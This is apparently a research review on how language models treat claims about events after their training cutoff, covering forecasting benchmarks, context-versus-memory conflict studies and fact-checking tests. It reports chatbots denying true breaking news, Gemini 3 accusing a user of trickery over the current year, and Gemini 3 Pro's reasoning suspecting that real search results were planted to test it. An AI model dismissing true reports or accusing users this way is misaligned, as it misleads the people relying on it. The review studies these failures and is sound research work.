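The finding depends on comparing two names that the researchers supplied. When the models could write freely, they often produced a definition or other text instead of a name, and no method consistently got them to give the newer name. A related pattern appears in ordinary question answering. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes an earlier test called evolveQA, based on dated reports from cloud companies and the World Health Organization. Models often gave an outdated answer when they answered in their own words but chose the current one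 from a list.

A user who names a new office-holder may therefore be repeating something the model learned in training. If the model's first answer is the previous holder, it may treat the change as a post-cutoff claim and give it a low prior, even though its training data supports the claim. Including the date of the claimed change in the question could help the model recall the new holder.

Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to find these conflicts without help, but it scored only 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 for Elbadry and colleagues' probes on the same measure. Hossain's probe had to detect two competing memories, while Elbadry's had to detect any change since the cutoff. Still, the gap shows that success in reading one kind of outdatedness from a model's activations doesn't guarantee success with another.

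### How well do models predict outcomes?

Even when it is clear that an election has taken place, a model still needs to estimate each candidate's probability of winning. Forecasting tests often measure the accuracy of such estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

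Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no search and no background information. This is close to the position of a model that has to form a prior from memory. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. A constant forecast, which gives every question a probability equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models did only slightly better. Of two older Qwen models, one did no better than the constant forecast and the other did worse.

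Some of the models may have seen the answers to some of those questions in training. Li and colleagues counted a question as later than the cutoff if it was settled on or after 30 June 2025, but their table lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, the latest in January 2026. The fourth, Opus 4.1, has an estimated cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score, so any answers the other three saw in training don't seem to have given them much of an advantage.

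A known date didn't make outcomes easy to predict. All four Claude models scored slightly worse on sports questions than they did overall, even though match dates are usually known in advance. However, scores for different subjects are hard to compare because they also depend on how evenly the outcomes are split within each subject.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested newer models on 287 questions, all to be answered as of 1 July 2026. They converted the Brier score to a scale where forecasting 50 per cent every time earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. From memory alone, eight models scored between 50 and 55, with Claude Opus 5.5 the best. When they could search for information published before July, they scored between 52 and 58, with GPT-6 Astra the best. On the 54 questions that also had a betting market, the leading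 models with search did about as well as the market, and every model without search did worse.

A forecaster can be accurate and still state probabilities that are too high or too low. Wang and colleagues measured calibration by grouping the forecasts into ten ranges and comparing the average probability in each with the share of events that happened. With search, the average gap was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate. Search improved calibration in seven of the eight models.

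Some of the errors involved schedules. Several models gave more weight to a specific launch window from social media than to a newer official statement. In another case, they applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin. On questions about technology, health and culture, many of which ask whether an announced event will happen as planned, search raised the average score by about 4 to 6 points. That suggests a plan remembered from training is a poor substitute for recent news about whether the plan has changed.

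Neither study separates events with fixed dates from the rest in its main results. Li and colleagues divide their questions by subject and by timing relative to the cutoff. Wang and colleagues come closer by drawing questions from two sources: recurring releases, such as company earnings and central bank decisions, and one-off events, such as elections, drug approvals and product launches. But elections have dates too, and they report scores by subject rather than by source.

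Such tests also include few true shocks. Wang and colleagues choose events that were already pending and attracting attention on the forecast date. A betting site may offer a question about a coup, but usually only once enough people think one is possible. The questions are therefore weak evidence of the probability a model would give to an event nobody had thought to ask about.

The usual measures would miss large errors in those probabilities anyway. Suppose an event has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening and a model puts it at 1 per cent. The error adds less than 0.0001 to the model's expected Brier score, and both probabilities fall in the lowest of Wang and colleagues' ten ranges. But if the model then sees a report with a likelihood ratio of 100, it will put the probability at 50 per cent when it should be 9 per cent.

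## Do models accept new information more readily about facts that change?

Suppose a user tells a model that a footballer has joined a new club and that he was born in a different city from the one in the model's training data. The player could have changed clubs since the data was collected, but the birthplace claim can be true only if the data was wrong. A model that used base rates of change would therefore accept the new club more readily than the new birthplace, if both claims came from equally good sources. Two tests for this kind of difference, published in 2024, had opposite results.

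### Two tests

Fierro and colleagues tested this on the changing and permanent facts they had collected from Wikidata. For each model, they picked facts that it answered correctly and with high confidence, in equal numbers from each group. They replaced each correct answer with another, randomly chosen answer to the same kind of question. They then told the model to imagine that the altered statement was true and gave it a sentence about the same fact to complete. They measured update success, the share of cases in which the model completed the sentence with exactly the new answer.

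The chat version of Llama 2 updated its answer for 53 per cent of changing facts and 40 per cent of facts with a single permanent answer. It did so for 39 per cent of facts with several permanent answers, such as a country's neighbours, so having several answers doesn't seem to make a fact easier to update. Four of the other five models also updated changing facts more often than single permanent ones. The exception was the original LLaMA, which updated 59 per cent of changing facts and 72 per cent of single permanent ones. Among the best-known subjects, every model except the original LLaMA still updated changing facts more often, although the gap for Llama 2's chat version shrank to 1.5 points in the most famous group. Among obscure subjects there was no clear pattern.

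*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models accept new information less readily about facts that change. It used trivia questions about 16 kinds of fact, such as who wrote the screenplay of *The Shining*. Facts that Wikidata's editors had changed more than once counted as temporal (2,495 questions), and a sample of those they had never changed counted as static (2,500 questions). The models answered each question without help, then again with a Wikipedia passage that contained either the original answer or a similar but wrong one.

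A model counted as persuaded if it switched to the passage's answer, and as stubborn if it repeated its own different answer. Llama 2's chat version was persuaded in 78 per cent of static cases and 61 per cent of temporal ones. It was stubborn in 6 per cent of static cases and 9 per cent of temporal ones. Mistral and Qwen2 were also persuaded less often about temporal facts.

Marjanović and colleagues' other measure, the coherent persuasion score, can detect a shift in a model's probabilities even when its most likely answer stays the same. They sampled ten answers without the passage and ten with it, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and averaged the model's word probabilities within each group. They then compared every group from before with every group from after:

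score = (1 / (R × U)) × Σ_r Σ_u KL(p_r, p_u)

R and U are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, and p_r and p_u are the average probabilities in each group. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and is larger the more they differ. A high score therefore means that the passage changed what the model was likely to write, though not necessarily towards the passage's answer. Llama 2's chat version scored 6.87 on static facts and 6.59 on temporal ones, a much smaller gap than in the share of cases persuaded.

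Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a fact with several versions in the training data leaves competing memories, making it harder for a passage to change the model's answer. Among the temporal facts, those with more edits had lower scores. The correlation of −0.27 is modest, accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation, but it was stronger than the one with the subject's popularity. Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers, repeated the conclusion in a lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, saying that retrieved text is less likely to update facts that change regularly. If so, retrieved text would be least effective at correcting the facts that most often need correction.

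### Swapping the methods

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, investigated why the two tests disagreed. They repeated each test on its own data and confirmed both results. They then applied each method to the other test's facts, converting questions into sentences to complete and vice versa. The persuasion measures also need realistic passages, which Fierro and colleagues' data lacks, so Dey and colleagues had Llama 3.3 write them in the style of Wikipedia. They kept the passages that a second model judged to support the fact, and replaced the answers with similar ones.

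The table gives their main figures. For facts classified by kind, "fixed" means those with a single permanent answer.

| How facts were classified | Measure | Model | Fixed facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By kind of fact | Update success | Llama 2 Chat | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| By kind of fact | Cases persuaded | Llama 2 Chat | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| By kind of fact | Persuasion score | Llama 2 Chat | 5.95 | 7.12 |
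| By number of edits | Cases persuaded | Llama 2 Chat | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| By number of edits | Persuasion score | Llama 2 Chat | 6.86 | 6.61 |
| By number of edits | Update success | Llama 2 Chat | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| By number of edits | Update success | Llama 2 | 55.1% | 55.8% |
| By kind of fact | Update success | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 69.4% | 68.7% |
| By kind of fact | Update success | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 37.7% | 47.4% |
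| By kind of fact | Update success | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 43.8% | 43.7% |

For Llama 2's chat version, the result depends on which facts the researchers used, not on how they measured acceptance. With facts classified by kind, changing facts were easier to update on all three measures, and they were also easier for Mistral and Qwen2 on the persuasion score. With facts classified by edits, fixed facts were easier to update on all three measures. They were also easier for two Falcon models on update success, and only the base version of Llama 2 showed practically no difference.

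Dey and colleagues describe the results on the second dataset as mixed, partly because other findings from the original study didn't hold there. For example, only two of four models were less accurate on temporal facts, and all four were slightly more confident about them. They conclude that neither claim holds generally, and that it is still unclear whether text in the prompt reliably overrides outdated memories.

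The two datasets are not equally good evidence about facts that change. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts in *DYNAMICQA*, or 55 per cent, had an edit count of two, which they say is only one more than the static facts. The temporal and static facts also include the same kinds of question, such as who directed a film. A finished film doesn't get a new director, so a second edit to that entry is more likely to be a correction or a change of wording. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found the same problem with footballers' entries. Sorting by kind of fact rather than edit count avoids this, since footballers do change clubs.

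The two tests also differ in whether the models could already answer correctly. Dey and colleagues corrected an error in the code for *DYNAMICQA* that had made the models look less accurate without a passage than they were. Even after the correction, Llama 2's chat version answered only 23 per cent of static questions and 18 per cent of temporal ones correctly without a passage. In most cases, the passage was therefore replacing a wrong answer rather than a correct one. Fierro and colleagues tested only facts that the model could already give correctly, which is closer to the case of a model that can name last year's health minister.

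The correlation with the number of edits still needs an explanation, because it holds among the temporal facts themselves. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, looked for it in five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, using 450 questions from the trivia collection PopQA. The subject's popularity clearly affected whether a model accepted a contradictory statement, but the number of edits had no effect. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference from the earlier result to *DYNAMICQA*'s inclusion of facts that change, such as who is prime minister. But Marjanović and colleagues also drew their temporal and static questions from PopQA. A more likely reason is that they counted edits to the particular fact, while Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the subject's entry.

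Dey and colleagues also report that the effect of model size is inconsistent: changing facts were harder to update in the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models and easier in the middle one. But the first two differences are only 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points, so they are closer to ties. Changing facts were easier to update than facts with several permanent answers at all three sizes, by 12 to 23 points. The advantage of changing facts varies a good deal between models, but these figures don't show that it reverses.

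### Imagining and believing

Even a consistent advantage for changing facts would not show that models use a prior. Someone told to imagine that Paris is in Italy should answer "Italy" when asked which country Paris is in, however improbable that is, because nobody is claiming that it is true. A model that followed Fierro and colleagues' instruction perfectly would score 100 per cent on both kinds of fact. The test measures how often something, probably the remembered answer, prevents the model from following the instruction.

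Memory could interfere less with changing facts for reasons unrelated to expecting a change. Models are less confident about such facts, and although the test used only answers given with high confidence, some difference in confidence may have remained. Changing a permanent fact can also contradict more of what a model learned in training. A new birthplace may conflict with a person's nationality and school, while a new club conflicts with very little.

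*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports that, after training on false versions of well-documented facts, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered only 18 per cent of questions about related facts correctly. The experiment changed the model rather than its prompt, so the result only suggests what might happen when a user states something false.

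Another problem is that the replacement answers may be unrealistic. In Fierro and colleagues' test, a footballer's new club could be any club that was a correct answer for some other player. Most of those clubs would have been unlikely even for a player who was about to move. The test therefore compares a very unlikely claim about a changing fact with an even less likely one about a permanent fact. Marjanović and colleagues chose replacements that resembled the original answer, but they didn't check whether these were realistic successors either.

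Neither test specifies when the change happened or how much time has passed since the model's cutoff. Both tests also group all changing facts together, so a president whose last term has ended and a president who has just been shot would count as the same kind of example. A model could do equally well on both examples without being able to tell which departure to expect.

*ViAdminShift* tests models on a real reform rather than invented replacements, and it stores the answers from before the change. But all its changes come from that one event, so there is no unexpected event to compare it with. *PURPOSE* (2026), a security study, examined false updates presented as genuine. They were slightly more effective on facts that change than on fixed ones, but not in every setting.

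### The effect of instructions

Newer models accept contradictory statements so readily that their priors may make little difference. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of the 450 questions, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 98 per cent of the time. Most of these questions are about creative works, whose directors and authors don't change, so a model relying on base rates of change should have rejected nearly all the statements.

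This doesn't necessarily mean that the models believed them, because a statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, in which the right answer is whatever the text says. On a sample of 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The share of false answers fell to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for Claude and 12 per cent for Gemini, but only to 51 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 71 per cent for DeepSeek V3. When told to use only the document, all five followed it every time. The choice of instruction changed acceptance by 29 to 94 percentage points, while the gap between changing and permanent facts for Llama 2's chat version was about 13.

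Models also accepted new information less often when they had already given an answer. In another version, each model first answered the question from memory and then read that a new source disagreed. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 84 per cent of the time overall, with rates of 95 per cent for obscure subjects and 71 per cent for well-known ones. The gap between obscure and well-known subjects was more than 20 percentage points for four of the five models. The fifth, Gemini, switched almost every time.

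It makes sense for a model to resist new information more on well-known subjects when the facts are permanent, because a well-documented answer is less likely to be wrong. This could be a serious mistake for facts that change. The name of the American president is among the best-documented facts in any model's training data, and it is certain to be out of date once the president's last term has ended. If resistance rises with how well documented the old answer is, a model would resist a correction most strongly in cases like this, where resistance is least justified. Jeripity Venkata didn't test changing facts, so this remains a conjecture.

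### Plausible and implausible contradictions

If models use something like a prior, an implausible claim should change their beliefs less than a plausible one. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this in *Task Matters*. They worked out what each model believed by asking the same question in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

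The most informative results come from a task in which the model had to choose among four answers using only its own knowledge, with a passage included as a distraction. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when the passage contradicted it plausibly.

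A model that weighs a report against what it already believes would show this pattern. But this model was told to ignore the passage, so any change in its answer was an error rather than a considered judgement. The plausible answers also came from existing collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so GPT-5.2 may have been trained on some of them and treated them as nearly as good as its own. The implausible passages were rewrites by GPT-4o and may have differed in style as well as content. Most importantly, plausibility here means fitting common sense and logic, and a coup can fit both and still be very unlikely to have happened in a given country this month.

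In another task, models read one passage that agreed with their belief and one that contradicted it, and had to report both answers. All six models scored 2 to 13 points higher when the contradiction was implausible. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't always rely more on plausible text. But the scores may be higher because an absurd contradiction is easier to notice, which would help with a task that rewards mentioning the disagreement.

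They also compared adding an explanation to a passage with repeating the passage until it was equally long. Repetition helped at least as much as an explanation when models had to answer from the passage, and distracted them less when they had to ignore it. Repetition did little to pull models away from their own knowledge, which is reassuring because copies add no evidence. In tasks that required both answers, however, the remaining errors tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often.

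### Revising a forecast after news

All the experiments so far record which answer a model gives. A prior is a probability, so a better test would ask the model for a probability before and after it reads a report. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, did this with real questions and dated news. They took yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts, and found comments that forecasters had posted on them. For each comment, they searched the preceding week's news and kept the most similar article. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

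Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, estimated the probability on the date of the question and again on the date of the news, this time with the news in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's change with the change in the human forecast over the same period. They used the human forecast rather than the final outcome because a good forecaster can rightly give a low probability to something that later happens.

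The models' forecast changes matched the direction of the human ones (up, down or unchanged) in only 22 to 35 per cent of cases, and picking a direction at random would match in 33 per cent. These figures don't support Yuan and colleagues' claim that models often get the direction right. The models did better when asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the best one matched the human direction 49 per cent of the time. Giving that model all the news so far instead of just the latest item reduced this to 44 per cent.

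Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models change their forecasts too little. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that the study's main results are squared differences between the models' changes and the human ones, which are large whether a model moves too little, too much or the wrong way. The main results don't include a comparison of the average size of the changes. The scales also differ, because Yuan and colleagues convert the human forecasts into a confidence score that reaches only 0.73 when the forecasters are certain, while a model's score can reach 1.

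Equally strong news should move the probability of a shock by far fewer percentage points than that of an even race, so a small change doesn't necessarily mean the model updated poorly. To test whether a model uses its prior, researchers would need to compare the change in odds for expected and unexpected events after equally strong reports. Yuan and colleagues don't measure how strong each news item is or separate scheduled events from others.

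Their study is still the closest of these experiments to a test of post-cutoff claims, since it uses real events, real dates and news from after October 2023. They chose that date to be safe because the models' exact cutoffs are unknown. But most of the news bears on a question that is still open, which is different from a report that something has already happened. The models tested are also far smaller than those most people use now.

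### Something learned and something heard

Jhang controlled the evidence more closely and tested more recent models, including gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each item had an image caption, a statement about the scene and a new sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. The new sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". If a model accounts for how reliable information is, the probability it gives the statement should change less with the second wording.

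In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the model moved further in the expected direction when the sentence was something it had "learned" than when someone had "said" it, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. gpt-6.1-sol moved an average of 25.3 points with "learned" and 5.4 points less with "said". Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved 22.0 points with "learned" and 3.1 points less with "said". The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, with a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and a small Qwen model.

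This is some evidence that models give hearsay a lower likelihood ratio, but it reveals little about their priors. Jhang's measure is half the difference between the probability after a supporting sentence and the probability after an opposing one:

movement = ((p_support − p_0) − (p_oppose − p_0)) / 2 = (p_support − p_oppose) / 2

The starting probability, p_0, cancels out, so the measure can't show whether p_0 was reasonable. There is also no correct size for the change, because the original annotators recorded only whether each sentence made the statement more or less likely. Jhang therefore doesn't claim that models adjust their probabilities too much or too little. The items are everyday scenes with no dates, so they also can't show whether models expect particular changes.

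The "someone said" wording also made models move in the wrong direction more often, which simple discounting wouldn't explain. For gpt-6.1-sol, these reversals rose from 9.2 to 11.7 per cent of cases. Some reversals are probably noise, because each probability came from a separate conversation. In the "learned" condition, roughly half to three-quarters of the reversals were 10 points or smaller.

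Other cases suggest that a model had rejected an implausible remark. In one item, the caption shows two college football players in a game, and the new sentence says that the players are all ten years old. A version of Google's Gemma 4 initially gave the statement about the scene an 80 per cent chance of being true. It lowered this to 0 when the new sentence was presented as something it had learned, but raised it to 100 when the sentence was presented as something a person had said. A low prior probability that the remark was true would justify staying near 80. Moving to 100 makes sense only if people are more likely to make such a remark when it is false.

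How Jhang asked for a probability sometimes mattered more than the source of the information. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average movement fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points in OLMo 2 and from 18.6 to 10.7 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only from 25.3 to 22.8 in gpt-6.1-sol. With a single estimate, those three models gave extreme probabilities (at most 5 per cent or at least 95) in 25 to 42 per cent of answers. Extreme answers are a particular problem for testing shocks because priors of 1 and 0.01 per cent differ by a factor of about a hundred in the odds, but that difference disappears if the model rounds both to zero.

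## Do models treat elections and releases differently from shocks in practice?

No published study seems to have sorted post-cutoff claims by how predictable the change was and measured how readily models accept them. A few studies come close. Pęzik and colleagues discarded predictable questions and kept 1,713 of about 8,400 candidates, but their benchmark tests recall rather than acceptance of reports. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* includes questions about postponements, cancellations and other shocks, but the correct answers ignore the shocks. The remaining evidence comes from a study of web search, a few widely shared failures and some tests of models as fact-checkers.

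### Deaths and ends of office

In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) compared deaths of public figures with departures from official posts, all from February to June 2026. They gave eight models a search tool and asked about each change directly and indirectly. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, the direct question asked whether he was alive, and the indirect one asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a book. They used an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person in all three trials without search. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had probably found the change.

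Models usually did worse on the indirect questions, and the drop was larger for deaths than for departures in 23 of 27 combinations of model, search tool and reasoning effort. With the developers' own search tools and high effort, the median drop was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 for departures. Most failures on deaths happened because the model ran no search that could have revealed the death. This was true of at least 75 per cent of these failures in 13 of the 15 set-ups where the researchers could see every search. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check offices more often because office-holders change routinely.

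That would be a sensible use of base rates, but the wording of the questions could also explain it. The requests about offices called for someone with current authority, such as a mayor who could sign a pledge on behalf of a city. That wording is a hint to check who the mayor is, and a request for a foreword has no similar hint. A model that applied base rates to individuals would also have checked whether Hoare, who was 92, was still alive. About one man in five of that age dies within a year, which is comparable to the risk that many office-holders will leave their posts.

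The study also doesn't separate scheduled departures from unscheduled ones. It counts Anne Hidalgo, who left office as mayor of Paris in March 2026 after a scheduled election, the same way as Markwayne Mullin, who left the United States Senate that month before his term ended.

The direct questions are better evidence of belief. With high effort and a common search tool, the models accepted both kinds of change almost every time, recognising 97 to 100 per cent of the deaths and 99.5 to 100 per cent of the departures. However, the death of an elderly person is not a rare shock. The test also included only people who had died or left office, so a model that always answered "no" when asked whether a person was still alive would have scored 100 per cent on the deaths.

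### Three widely shared failures

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, *Wired* asked the free versions of four chatbots why this had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which excerpts the *Wired* article, quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." ChatGPT blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise, saying Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

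In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published excerpts from the reasoning that the model displays before its answers. When the user asked who led the American Department of War, the model found recent pages that mentioned Donald Trump's second term, but its reasoning treated them as satire or an alternative reality. In response to other questions, its reasoning treated the AI models GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative and reports of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk as simulated. Its final answers were still mostly right, including that Pete Hegseth led the department.

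The third failure involved the current date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a November 2025 test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Gemini 3 had training data up to 2024 and initially had no internet access. Its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could search, its replies accepted the date and included an apology.

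| System | Reported change | Kind of change | Web search | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Perplexity, 3 January | Capture of Maduro | Rare shock | Not used, or no current results | Denied it |
| Claude and Gemini, 3 January | Capture of Maduro | Rare shock | Used | Reported it |
| ChatGPT, 5 January | Capture of Maduro | Rare shock | Used | Reported it |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Result of the 2024 election | Scheduled, with an uncertain outcome | Used | Doubted it in its reasoning |
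| Gemini 3 Pro | Next numbered AI models | Expected releases | Used | Doubted them in its reasoning |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Assassination of Kirk | Rare shock | Used | Doubted it in its reasoning |
| Gemini 3 | The year is 2025 | Certain | Off, then on | Rejected it, then accepted it |

Models do not always doubt shocks and accept scheduled changes. Two chatbots reported the capture within hours, while Gemini 3 doubted an election result and even what year it was.

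Other chatbots got the capture right, so its improbability alone can't explain why ChatGPT and Perplexity denied it. The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes the denials to inconsistent decisions about when to search. ChatGPT's training cutoff was September 2024, yet it answered the same question correctly on 5 January by searching. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Marcus found that ChatGPT's answer had already improved a couple of hours after the magazine's test, and suspected a patch for this particular problem.

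Improbability may still have affected whether the chatbots searched. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and according to CJR the flag led the system to use less computing power on the answer. If strange questions get less effort, a chatbot will check shocks least carefully, even though it can only learn about them by searching. But Perplexity didn't say what had triggered the flag. Asking the same chatbots about a scheduled change would have helped, such as New York's new mayor taking office two days earlier, on a date known years in advance. If ChatGPT had denied that too, its problem would have been with recent news in general.

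### Why would a model doubt an election?

The Gemini cases are easier to explain if the model had the wrong date. If a model gives a 99 per cent chance that an election hasn't taken place yet, then a candidate with an even chance of winning has only a 0.5 per cent chance of having already won. The election result then looks as improbable as a shock. The verb tense tests described earlier suggest that this can happen even when the prompt includes the date, because models often state a date correctly without applying it.

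Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge may also have ended earlier than its official cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to answer 99 per cent of their questions about events after mid-June 2024, although its official cutoff was January 2025. If Gemini 3 Pro had a similar gap, the November 2024 election could have happened after its knowledge ended.

Another possible cause is suspicion of a test. In some of the excerpts, Gemini 3 Pro considered whether someone had invented the search results to test it. This suspicion affects the likelihood ratio instead of the prior, because testers might show a model the same pages whether or not the events were real. A model that suspected this would discount reports of elections and assassinations equally.

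The excerpts don't separate doubt about the election from doubt about other details, though. The pages that mentioned Trump's second term also used the name Department of War, which the government adopted only in September 2025. A reader with knowledge up to 2024 might have accepted the election result but found the name suspicious. It is also unclear how much the doubts mattered, since the final answers were mostly right.

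These cases don't show how often such errors happen, because people share the striking ones and hardly anyone publishes a screenshot of a chatbot accepting an election result. Newer models have also replaced the ones involved. The cases show that a model can doubt a scheduled change, but not whether models doubt shocks more often.

### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

Fact-checking tests cover many more claims, although they don't separate scheduled changes from shocks. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on about 6,000 claims, letting them answer true, false or unknown, and compared their results on claims from before 2024 with those on claims from 2025. GPT-4o's score fell from 70 to 49 out of 100, and its share of "unknown" answers rose from 8 to 29 per cent. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell from 0.41 to −0.02, which is no better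 than guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest drop in score, from 73 to 64.

Web search raised GPT-4o's overall score from 64.5 to 83.8. But to save money, Yang and colleagues used search only on claims the model had got wrong. Search therefore had no chance to turn right answers into wrong ones, so its true benefit is probably smaller.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models as fact-checkers in several languages and found that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were more accurate on claims from after their training cutoffs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 73 per cent on earlier claims and 80 per cent on later ones, and GPT-3.5's was 66 and 80 per cent.

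The mix of true and false claims could explain some of the disagreement. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, fact-checkers rate more than 75 per cent of the claims they review as false or misleading. A model that rejected every claim would be right at least 75 per cent of the time on a typical collection. If models become more sceptical about events after their cutoff, their accuracy could rise on mostly false claims even though they reject more real news. The main score in *RealFactBench* gives equal weight to true and false claims, so the same shift could lower it. Testing whether models doubt real news more after their cutoff would require the share of true claims they reject and the share of false claims they accept, both before and after the cutoff.

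### Doubt about unusual but genuine news

*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides these shares, at least indirectly. It describes a system with two checkers, both running on GPT-4o. One judges a video by its content and the other searches the web. A small model then combines their verdicts.

Luo and colleagues report that the content checker shows "heightened skepticism toward unusual but genuine events". Their evidence is one error from each of two datasets. In the first, the checker rejected a genuine report that a steel rod had impaled a man at a construction site, on the grounds that such an accident was highly improbable. In the second, it rejected a video about President Biden partly because the video mentioned 29 February 2024, which it wrongly treated as a nonexistent date. 2024 was a leap year, so anyone could have predicted that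 date centuries ahead. The second error was about the calendar and had nothing to do with how unusual the event was.

The full results don't suggest that the content checker was generally too sceptical of Chinese videos like the one about the accident. Luo and colleagues list how often each combination of verdicts occurred, which makes it possible to calculate each checker's errors:

| Checker | Videos | Genuine videos called fake | Fake videos called fake |
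|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Chinese | 6% | 50% |
| Web search | Chinese | 40% | 71% |
| Content | English | 36% | 55% |
| Web search | English | 51% | 86% |

In both languages, the checker that searched rejected more genuine videos than the one that relied on content. For the steel rod video, it searched only in English for an accident reported on a Chinese platform, found no credible reports, and concluded that the video was probably false. A failed search is weak evidence against an event unless the search would probably have found it if it were real. That is nearly always true of national elections but often not of unusual local events. A model that treats every failed search alike will reject more genuine local shocks than election results, even if it has no view on how likely either was beforehand.

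A story's subject can also affect whether a model believes it. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) compared genuine celebrity stories with genuine hard news, such as politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called stories fake at a rate 10.1 percentage points higher for celebrity stories than for hard news, and for GPT-5.2 the gap was 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the stories in the style of hard news had little consistent effect. A study that compared election results with sudden celebrity deaths could therefore find that models doubted the deaths more simply because they were celebrity news.

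### The missing experiment

A controlled comparison would cross three kinds of change with true and false claims, using the same subjects throughout. For example:

| Subject | Scheduled | Frequent but unscheduled | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | A candidate won the election | The health minister resigned | A foreign force captured the president |
| Football | A team won the league | A club dismissed its coach | The league expelled a club |
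| Business | A company released its annual model | The chief executive left | The company collapsed overnight |

Each true claim would need a matching false claim of the same kind. If the true claim is that a club dismissed its coach, the false one would be about a similar club that kept its coach. For an election, the false claim would name the runner-up as the winner. Both claims would have the same wording, length and source, and refer to dates equally long after the model's cutoff. Each prompt would have two versions, one with today's date and one without, to test whether uncertainty about the date reduces belief in scheduled changes.

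All the events would have to come after the latest cutoff of any model tested, which is why Phukan and colleagues started in February 2026. The researchers would also have to classify each change as scheduled or unanticipated using only information from before the cutoff, as *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* requires of its critic. Otherwise, they might count a resignation announced before the cutoff as a surprise because the minister left after it.

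Researchers should also let models answer that they can't tell, and should count these answers separately. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95 per cent of questions about events after its last detected cutoff, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32 per cent. Counting these refusals as disbelief would make Claude Sonnet 4 seem far more sceptical of news than gpt-oss-120b.

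Researchers would test each claim on a model twice, once with search off and once with search on. With search on, all models should use the same saved collection of web pages, so that later news can't change the results. The researchers would record whether the model searched, whether it found the relevant report and whether it treated the report as true. ChatGPT's denial on 3 January seems to have happened because it didn't search, while Gemini 3 Pro found the news but treated it as doubtful. Some collections should contain only pages from the first hour after an event, when even a careful search may find nothing.

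### Discrimination or readiness to believe?

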